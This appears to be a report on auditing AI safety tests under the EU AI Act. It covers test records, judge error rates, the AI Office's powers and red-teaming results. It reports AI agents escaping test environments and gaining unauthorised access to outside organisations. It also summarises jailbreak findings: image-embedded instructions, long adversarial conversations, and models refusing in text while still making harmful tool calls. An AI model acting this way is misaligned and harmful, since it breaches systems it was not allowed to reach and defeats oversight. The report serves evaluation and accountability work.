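| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; at most 800 tokens per reply; five replies per wording | Could somebody else repeat the run? |
| Judge and error rate | A language model with written criteria; it caught 80 of 100 labelled failures and passed 99 of 100 labelled harmless replies | How often is the judge wrong? |
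| Result | 10 of 500 replies flagged; two people read the ten and confirmed five, all from one wording | What did the test find? |
| Raw logs | All 500 inputs, replies and verdicts; file fingerprint lodged with an outside time-stamping service on 10 November | Does the score match the replies, and has anyone changed the file? |
| Severity | High: a stranger could learn when a traveller will be away from home | How bad is one failure? |
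| Owner | Head of product security | Who has to act? |
| Fix | From 17 November, the database releases only bookings that belong to the logged-in account | Did the company remove the cause? |
| Retest | 24 November, build 2.8: no flags in 500 attempts with 500 different wordings, or in 50 more tries of the wording that had worked | Did the fix work? |
| Remaining risk | Attacks over several messages are untested; the managing director accepted this until the next model change | What could still go wrong, and who accepted it? |

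The first field prevents the easy mistake of filing this test as proof of "AI Act compliance." The Munich chatbot is not high-risk, so Article 15 does not apply to it, and Article 50 does not cover leaks of personal data. The test is still useful, but it concerns the company's duty to keep personal data secure.

An auditor can use the recorded version, system prompt and settings to check whether the tested chatbot is still the one on sale, for example by comparing that prompt with the current one.

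The record includes both the judge's count and the human one. The judge flagged 10 replies, a failure rate of 2%. Human reviewers confirmed five of them, which gives a rate of 1%, or roughly 1.3% after allowing for failures the judge probably missed. If the company had kept only the human count, an auditor could not tell whether the reviewers had corrected the judge's mistakes or dismissed real failures. With the raw replies, the auditor can read the five rejected flags and decide.

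Severity needs its own field because the rate does not measure it. A chatbot that makes a tasteless joke in 2% of replies has the same rate as one that reveals a stranger's travel dates in 2% of replies. The owner should be someone with the authority to change the product, since a finding assigned to "the AI team" can easily stay open for months.

The fix deserves the closest reading, because blocking only the wording that worked would have let the old test pass while leaving the database open to other wordings. Limiting what the database releases removes the cause, whatever the customer writes. The company should also search its real conversations for the same trick. If a customer found it first, there may have been a personal data breach, which companies normally have to report to a data protection authority within 72 hours.

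The retest uses each new wording once because repeated tries of one wording are not independent. With no flags in 500 attempts, the upper end of the interval is about 0.8%, or just under 1% if the judge misses one failure in five, so the result narrowly meets the limit. The last field has an expiry condition because nobody can accept a risk in advance for a future model.

The Vienna firm could use almost the same record for its recruitment assistant, but the responsible person would have to date and sign the report. For a Model Report, the Paris company would add its elicitation methods, any human baseline and the random samples.

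### Tests and limits fixed in advance

The result means much less without the entry "Limit set on 2 November". Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 3%. One run of 500 attempts has about an 11% chance of scoring 2% or lower. If the company runs the test ten times and shows the auditor only the best result, that chance rises to about 70%, without the company falsifying anything.

Scientists guard against this with pre-registration, which means recording the question, method and criteria for success before seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that a company needs this safeguard more when a test is easy to repeat, because it could otherwise keep trying until it likes the answer. The paper is responding to some researchers' argument that pre-registration makes little sense for AI experiments because a test that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar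 is easy to repeat. It adds that researchers can register decision thresholds as well as hypotheses, and that they may still explore if they label the results as exploratory.

The judge is one of the things a provider should choose before testing, because choosing it after seeing the scores from different judges would give the provider a lot of room to choose its conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a registered study with 60,112 scored evaluations of six models. Gringras also checked how the findings would have changed if a simple keyword rule, instead of a language model, had identified refusals. Four of five exploratory findings would have come out differently, and some would have reversed.

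The study also shows how to correct a registered plan. Gringras found that the questions meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not measure it, reported the problem, added a new test in a dated addendum and kept the old questions as a control. An auditor should expect plans to change, and a dated change with a reason is a good sign. Gringras writes that pre-registration is still "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", so an auditor who insists on it will reject most existing evidence. For older tests, asking when the company chose its limit and what it had seen by then is more practical.

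A company could also run its test in secret, register the plan afterwards and then repeat the run, and a time stamp cannot rule this out. An auditor can compare the number of model requests on the supplier's bills with the number in the disclosed logs, or add new test inputs after the company has committed to its method. The second check is stronger because the company cannot have practised on inputs that did not yet exist.

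### Whether the record is whole and unaltered

Missing tests are harder to find than false ones, so the Munich company should keep a numbered list of all its runs, including failed, interrupted and embarrassing ones. If the list goes from run 14 to run 17, the auditor can ask about runs 15 and 16.

Even a genuine record may cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a tool that recorded the contents of 3,413 public internet addresses but may have read only part of the content at 82 of them. A digital fingerprint of a partly read page is authentic evidence of only the part that was read. They therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the tester excluded and why. In the Munich test, all 500 attempts finished, the inputs came from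 one list of 100 wordings in two languages, and the testers left out attacks over several messages. The company should add its reason for that exclusion.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade how hard it would be to falsify the evidence. The lowest grade is for an AI system's own account of what it did. Logs under the provider's control rank one step higher, because the system cannot rewrite them, although the provider can. For the next grade, the provider lodges a fingerprint of the log with an outsider. This is a short code that a program calculates from the file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone edits even one character. The fingerprint protects against later changes, but a dishonest provider could still have invented the log before lodging it. The top grade requires special hardware that certifies which program produced the record.

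For most chatbot tests, the third of these four grades seems a sensible target. Time-stamping a file costs little, but certified hardware is hard to justify for a travel chatbot. Buscemi and colleagues also include tamper-evident logs among their checks for high-risk systems.

### Who ran the test, and who could repeat it

Independence is also a matter of degree. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for control over the auditor starts with self-review, then moves to a second team under the same management, an outside firm paid by the company, and finally an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms are done by an outside firm that the audited company pays.

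Payment is a problem even if the fee does not depend on the result, because the auditor may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditing often treats a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Specialist AI auditors may be unable to stay below such a limit because there are so few leading AI developers. The audit report should at least disclose who paid, how much of the auditor's income came from the client, and whether any of the auditors recently worked there. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, with its comments kept on file so that readers can see what changed.

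Automated testing adds another kind of dependence. If the Munich company's judge runs on the same Paris model as its chatbot, both may misinterpret the same Italian idiom or fail on the same deceptive prompt. If the errors of judges built on that model have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent judges, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. Having one person read a sample of replies could be more useful than adding ten more copies of the judge.

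Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on control, shared technology and the quality of the evidence, and the lowest of the three becomes its overall grade. The Munich test would score zero overall if its judge were based on the Paris model, even though it has a time-stamped log. A zero seems too harsh, since it puts a careful internal test on the same level as a chatbot's description of itself. The three separate grades are more informative. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a typical internal audit of an AI agent would uncover only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but that figure depends on values they assumed rather than measured.

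An auditor can rely less on trust if the test is reproducible. A second team's failure rate should be compatible with the first team's, though it will not get exactly the same ten flags. The test can be repeated only while the old model version still runs, and after that the log is the only evidence left. The Munich company should therefore ask the Paris company how long each fixed version will remain available, and finish any outside check before then.

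Software can reduce the clerical work and prevent some mismatches. Most teams write their compliance documents separately from the code, according to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026). The paper adapts OSCAL, a format for security records, so that the training process produces the evidence and the version number in the file comes from the program that ran. But the format cannot guarantee that the legal labels are right. The paper describes its two test systems, for credit scoring and medical imaging, as Annex III systems, although AI in medical devices normally comes under Annex I.

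Any audit conclusion should also state when it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues suggest tying its validity to the model version, the safety settings and the way customers access the product, and automatically downgrading the conclusion after a material change. Otherwise, a company could still be showing customers a November report in June, after replacing the model twice.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

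Companies have serious reasons not to hand over complete records. The standing instructions may contain months of commercial work. A log of successful jailbreaks could help others repeat them, and an answer key for a biological weapons test may be dangerous. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

These are strong arguments against publishing the records, but not against keeping them or showing them to an auditor. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act cover what authorities receive, including Model Reports. A company whose log contains a working jailbreak has even more reason to document the jailbreak and how the company fixed it.

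For private audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend methods that other industries already use. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on locked-down computers under a confidentiality agreement. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members may read secret documents but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit can also be split so that no single auditor sees everything. The auditor's tests need protection too, because a company that can watch them can train its model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that keeps each side's material hidden from the other, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

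McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave hazardous details out of the public version, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement about what it saw. Readers then have to trust the third party, but they no longer depend on the company's word alone. Reed and colleagues applied the same rule when grading the three public reports, giving credit for details withheld on security grounds if a third party had vouched for them.

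Some risk remains, since every additional person with access could leak something, and an auditor who works for several rivals might carry ideas between them. That can justify a smaller audit team or an extra locked room, but not hiding the date of the limit or the judge's error rate. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, in line with practice in financial auditing.

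## How can the AI Office check a provider's results, and what has it done so far?

If a company refuses to open its files, a private auditor can count the refusal as evidence against it but cannot force it to cooperate. The AI Office has been able to compel providers of general-purpose models to cooperate since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and fine the provider. It made its first demand for information within three weeks of that date, but by early December it had not publicly used its other powers.

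### Four powers over model providers

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 91 | Demand the model's documentation and other information | It needs the information to assess compliance |
| Article 92 | Test the model, with its own staff or outside experts | The answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To order risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
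| Article 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to reply |

Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Commission can test a model with systemic risk without first demanding documents, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. If it only wants to check compliance, it must first request information and find the answers insufficient. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

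The AI Office can hold a similar dialogue before it orders measures under Article 93. If the Paris company offered to block attackers after 50 tries, the Commission could make that offer binding and close the case. It could reopen the case if the company broke its promise.

The Commission can order a provider to reduce risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A thin red-team report is therefore not enough on its own to justify an order, and the Commission's power to issue one depends partly on how well it can test models.

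### Testing the model itself

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

When the Commission requests access, it must specify the tools, the components and the deadline. It can ask for the programming interface that customers use, the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission may need only an ordinary account to test filters, but it may need the weights to test whether retraining could remove the model's refusals.

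The Commission can also set a minimum speed. At ten requests an hour, a test with 3,000 attempts would take almost two weeks.

The provider may have to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, as far as needed to protect the tests' integrity and confidentiality. This prevents the provider from training on the test inputs, but it also leaves the provider without its own record to dispute the result with.

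Once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, the provider can get the documents they mention, with confidential parts removed. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file, except the Commission's internal documents. The article on file access does not specify whether an evaluation's raw logs count as internal. A provider facing a fine over an attack success rate would have good reason to insist on seeing those logs.

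The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them from a list drawn up after an open call, hire them through public procurement or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources, as well as earlier appointments by the Commission. It must also consider contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

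A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban could leave the Commission with few people to appoint, because some of the most experienced evaluators learned by working with AI developers. The provider may object to an expert, but its objection is a ground for dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

Suppose the Paris company reported no successful jailbreaks in 2,900 attempts, and the Commission's experts then succeed in 5 of 500. The experts' success rate is 1% (95% interval about 0.4% to 2.3%), so chance alone would very rarely produce the difference. The experts may have used better attacks or a different judge, or tested a version with different filters.

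They could narrow this down by rerunning the company's original 2,900 inputs. If none succeeds, the company probably reported its results correctly but used weak attacks, which raises a question under Article 55. If many succeed, the company's judge may have failed to flag them, the product may have changed, or the company's report may have been wrong, which can itself lead to a fine.

### Urgent measures and the right to reply

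The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before that, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act, and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement.

A provider might challenge such an order in court. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but not extend it. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model.

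Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It may ignore anything that arrives late. The 21-day minimum is about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the General-Purpose AI Code suggests for most evaluations. Unless the Commission allows more time, a provider accused of poor testing probably cannot repeat a full evaluation before the deadline and will have to defend itself mainly with evidence it already has.

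Companies that build on a model can also prompt an investigation. The Munich company could complain if the Paris company promised a watermark in its documentation that its detector never found. If the complaint led the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission would have to let the Munich company comment before closing them without a fine.

### The first information requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without risking a fine, although it may not give a misleading answer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out, however, that refusing an information request under the AI Act is itself a ground for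 a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission can send a second request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that week that the recipients of the requests included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but she did not name them. The Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

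The table lists the subjects that Virkkunen mentioned, with examples of records that the Paris company could use in its reply.

| Subject of the request | Useful records |
| --- | --- |
| Preventing people or AI from stealing the model | Security reviews, and a list of who can reach the weights |
| Access for external evaluators | Contracts, dates of access and the model versions supplied |
| Response to outside safety recommendations | Each recommendation, with the company's decision and reasons |
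| Monitoring after release | Abuse reports, blocked accounts and response times |
| Copyright and training data | The published summary and the copyright policy |

An attack success rate would not be a direct answer to any of these questions. The AI Office began by asking how companies organise their security and testing, which is sensible, because it can learn little from a score until it knows who tested the model and what the company did with the findings. However, Virkkunen only outlined the requests, and the Office may also have asked for test results.

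Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. By his reading, they should also have signed the General-Purpose AI Code or found another way to meet the duties in its three chapters. In his experience, supervision before August was "very cooperative". In March, however, an AI Office official said that larger providers were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

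The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful for checking test results, because an employee might be the only person who can tell the Office about test runs that a company left out of its report.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

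The Commission responded publicly on 11 September, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October. In them, the AI Office asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether any affected organisations were based in the EU.

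The formal requests may matter if the AI Office moves on to a compliance evaluation. Article 92 allows one when information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and a provider could argue that documents it volunteered do not count as such information. The provider could no longer argue this if its replies to the formal requests were also insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any findings or fines in either case.

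Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Anyone who runs an automated suite against an agent should therefore expect questions about the test environment as well as the score. The test record should describe which networks and accounts the agent could reach, who checked that it was isolated, and how staff would notice if it got out.

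### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before that point. If an agent ran on an unreleased model, its developer can argue that the model was not legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 did not apply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that called the Hugging Face breach a murky area for this reason.

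A policy argument also supports the exemption, since developers build many prototypes that they never release and lawmakers did not want to require a compliance file for each one. A company facing a fine can also argue that the law must make clear in advance what it punishes.

The main counterargument comes from Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if nothing before release could count. Recital 114 likewise calls for appropriate measures along a model's entire lifecycle. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

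The companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a model must meet that definition before the article applies. On that reading, "development" would mean work on models that the company later releases and further work on those already on sale. The General-Purpose AI Code's commitments on testing during development do not change this, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

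Under an exception in Article 2(8), the Act still covers "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test becomes real-world once an agent reaches another organisation's computers. The argument seems weak, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company meant to run such a trial.

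The research exemption covers work before release, so it offers little protection if the models were already on the market when they were tested. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which suggests but does not prove that it was already on sale. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

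If both models were unreleased, the companies probably have the stronger argument about the tests themselves, based on the definition in Article 3(63). The Commission would have a better chance if it could show that the same weaknesses affected models already on the market and that the companies had failed to assess them. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Laws on computer intrusion and data protection can still apply to unreleased models.

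### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Only the AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains, so national authorities cannot make up for a shortage of staff in Brussels. Shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect, Stan put the size of its evaluation unit at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen had told Parliament earlier in the year that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The figures of 36 and over 40 may reflect different dates or ways of counting. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds and that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also provided support.

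A unit of 36 could complete roughly six full model evaluations a year if it spent a third of its time on them. This estimate assumes that an evaluation needs five people for 20 working days on each of the Code's four specified risks, or 400 person-days per model. It also assumes that each person works 220 days a year, which gives the unit 7,920 person-days in total. At that rate, the AI Office could examine a few models closely but could not retest every new release.

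Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. However, the news site Forkast reported that the office was recruiting about 40 contract staff, with applications due by 8 September.

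Outside experts can add specialist skills for a particular evaluation, but Lawfare notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. The AI Office also competes for these evaluators with the companies it supervises, which need external evaluators too.

The scientific panel has 60 members, most of them academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They serve renewable 24-month terms. They can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluation methods, and on 9 October they held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents. The panel gives the office expertise it would struggle to hire, but people with other jobs cannot replace a permanent testing team. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. These two know what the chapter was meant to achieve, though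 the Commission may prefer someone else to judge whether the chapter's methods work.

More staff would not remove every obstacle. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. These teams could see abandoned test runs and internal disagreements that never appear in written reports, but they would need safeguards against becoming too close to the people they supervise.

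For products such as the Munich chatbot, supervision depends on national authorities, and many countries started late. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was 2 August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Other countries may have followed since. A country that has not notified the Commission may still have a working authority, but the delay is a poor sign for companies and users that need to know whom to contact. National authorities can ask the scientific panel for help through the AI Office, under rules published on EUR-Lex. That could give a small authority access to a testing specialist, but the authority would still need its own staff to choose which products to examine and to follow up the results.

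## Why can a good test result be wrong?

When the Munich company retested its travel chatbot on 24 November, the judge flagged none of the 500 replies. The upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate was about 0.8%, but the interval accounts only for chance. The chatbot could still fail much more often in real use if, for example, the judge misses most failures or the model was trained on the test questions.

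Much of the research on these errors uses older open models because researchers can run fixed versions of them. The percentages are good evidence of how a test can mislead, but they are not estimates for products on sale in December 2026.

### Judges that disagree about the same replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight judges on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers also read every reply and counted 48 (4.6%) as failures. The paper reports both false positives and false negatives for four of the judges.

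| Judge | Failures missed, out of 48 | Harmless replies flagged, out of 992 | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that looks for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate looks close to the human figure, but only 13 of its 58 flags were real failures. Its false alarms happened to offset the failures it missed in the total.

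Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 failures it missed were replies to requests for misinformation. The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff for failure. For one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 counted as a failure but 1.3% if only a 5 did. Two judges disagreed about which model was safer, although the human labels showed little difference between the models.

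The main remedy is for people to check a sample of replies, and disagreement between judges can show them where to look. All eight judges passed 918 of the replies and flagged ten. If people had read only those ten and the 112 on which the judges disagreed, they would have found at least 45 of the 48 failures by reading 12% of the replies. (Llama Guard 3 missed only three failures, so at most three can be among the replies that every judge passed.)

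This shortcut fails when the judges make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found that, for some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. The company should therefore also read a random sample of the replies that every judge passed. Human readers can miss errors too. Wan's team found that an annotator may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

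An auditor should also ask how a company calculated its judge's error rates. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two experts check 270 replies and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% (10 errors) and a false negative rate of 9.6% (26 errors). Both rates are the number of errors divided by all 270 replies. The paper's other numbers imply that the judge missed about 13% of the real violations and flagged about 13% of the harmless replies.

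### Harmless replies that count as failures

False alarms can make a product look worse than it is. In Wan's experiment, OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 replies from one model that the human reader considered harmless. At least 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation is given only the reply, so it may flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

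Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because many suites count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one reply. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a run of 1,000 harmless replies has about a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an example in which the attack method that seemed most successful, which can make up to 10,000 tries per request, became the least successful after correction for false alarms.

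On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four judges in that study were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. This means that a flag alone is weak evidence of a failure. But judges aren't necessarily wrong about half of all replies, because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that make up an ordinary run.

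If a test raises false alarms, a company might make its chatbot refuse ordinary questions to improve its score, and an authority that relies on an unchecked score might accuse a provider of a breach that never happened.

If there are few flags, people can read all of them, as the Munich company did after its first test. This removes most false alarms but finds none of the failures that the judge missed. For larger runs, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies to a request before counting the attack as a success. The paper also describes a test limited to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. The judges' average accuracy rose, but only to 70%, and the test no longer covered the harms that are hardest to recognise.

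### Questions the model has seen before

Public probes can leak into a model's training data, and developers may use them to teach the model to refuse. The model can then refuse the familiar wording without having learned to recognise the danger behind it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence of such leaks across 20 benchmarks. Some base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and answers. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking of models changed. These benchmarks did not test safety, but published safety-test prompts can leak the same way.

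*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails, which are classifiers that block harmful requests before they reach a model. It used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The guardrail with the best overall score was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Another guardrail's score fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Part of the drop may have occurred because the guardrails had been trained on some of the public prompts. But the new prompts may also have been harder, since many of them presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. To separate the two explanations, testers need new prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

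A private test set makes leaks less likely. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for habits such as flattery, ranks models on both public opening messages and conversations that its developers keep private. The two rankings of 15 models were similar, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 means identical order). This suggests that recent improvements extend beyond the published messages.

Each test of a hosted model sends the private questions to its provider, so they don't stay private forever. Whether a question is unseen also depends on the model's age. *GuardNet* (2026) used JailbreakBench prompts as an unseen test for older detectors, although Young had already counted the same collection as public. A company should therefore date its private questions and replace them regularly.

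Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against testers who adapt to them. Automatically generated tests can supply some of the variety that a fixed list lacks, and Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which they found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed suites. For the most serious risks, a provider still needs skilled testers with enough time to change their approach.

### EU languages

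Safety training and testing still rely heavily on English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested models on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The smaller of two Llama 3.1 models failed on 0.6% of the requests in English, 13% in Czech, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The larger one failed on 3.3% in English and 7.4% in Slovenian. An English score would have been a poor guide to the smaller model's safety in Latvian, and somewhat misleading about the larger model's safety in Slovenian.

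*Schützen* (2026) tested 15 models in German, Bulgarian or both, and most gave safe replies more than 95% of the time. However, Llama Guard 3, which judged the full test, was unreliable in Bulgarian. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, but mainly because most replies were safe. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 105%, barely above the 100% that a judge would get by passing every reply. If it correctly passed 98% of the safe replies, for example, it caught only 7% of the unsafe ones.

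Government testers found similar problems with judges. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in ten languages, with participants from the EU and France. The judge and the human readers disagreed on 8.3% of the French replies and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. Most often, the judge had passed a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

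A company should test every language it offers and have fluent speakers check the judge in each. Vij and colleagues advise against literal translation, because names and cultural references may need to change too. Training in more languages can improve the model itself. Krasnodębska's team started with a version of the larger Llama model that others had altered to stop it refusing, and trained it to refuse again. With English examples only, it failed on 19.8% of the Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. For the smaller model, English examples alone worked about as well as the full set.

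### Long conversations

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request at first may give in later. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing the same harmful goal. They tested three open models on two requests, with 2,500 long conversations for each pairing of model and request. Between 85% and 100% of the first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%.

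The study covers only two requests, and no person checked its automated judge, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the decline appeared in all six combinations. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) also found that safety scores in Japanese medical conversations fell within three turns.

The Munich company's retest used only single messages, and the company recorded this as a remaining risk. It can reduce that risk by testing conversations as long as its customers' longest ones. Salmani and Lewis also recommend safeguards that follow the whole conversation, but they did not test any.

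### Images and tools

Moving a request from text into an image can also change the result. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three models on harmful instructions given either as text or inside an image, along with a simple safety reminder. With 100 test samples, the failure rate rose from 0% with text to 51.5% with images for one model, from 2.0% to 21.0% for another and from 25.3% to 39.2% for the third. The type of output matters too, as *UniSAFE* (2026) reports that GPT-5 failed, on average, on 8.1% of tasks with text output and 33.0% of those with image output.

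Testing languages and images separately is not enough. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) contains 100,440 harmful pairs of images and text in ten languages. Models failed more often in languages with less training data when the danger was mainly in the text, but more often in the major languages when it was mainly in the image. Few companies can test every combination, so it makes sense to start with those their customers use most and those where a failure would do the most harm.

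For agents, a judge also has to check actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching requests with and without tools, such as functions for transferring money or retrieving patient records. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden action when it had tools. The researchers had reworded the requests to fit the tools, so access to tools may not explain the whole gap.

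A model sometimes refuses a request in writing but still makes the harmful tool call. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A judge that reads only the text would pass all of these responses.

The remedy is to record every tool call and check it against a list of forbidden actions. Gupta and colleagues used 20 fixed rules, which wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. Such rules take few resources to run and give consistent results, but they can't catch harmful actions that aren't on the list.

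### Passing once and passing every time

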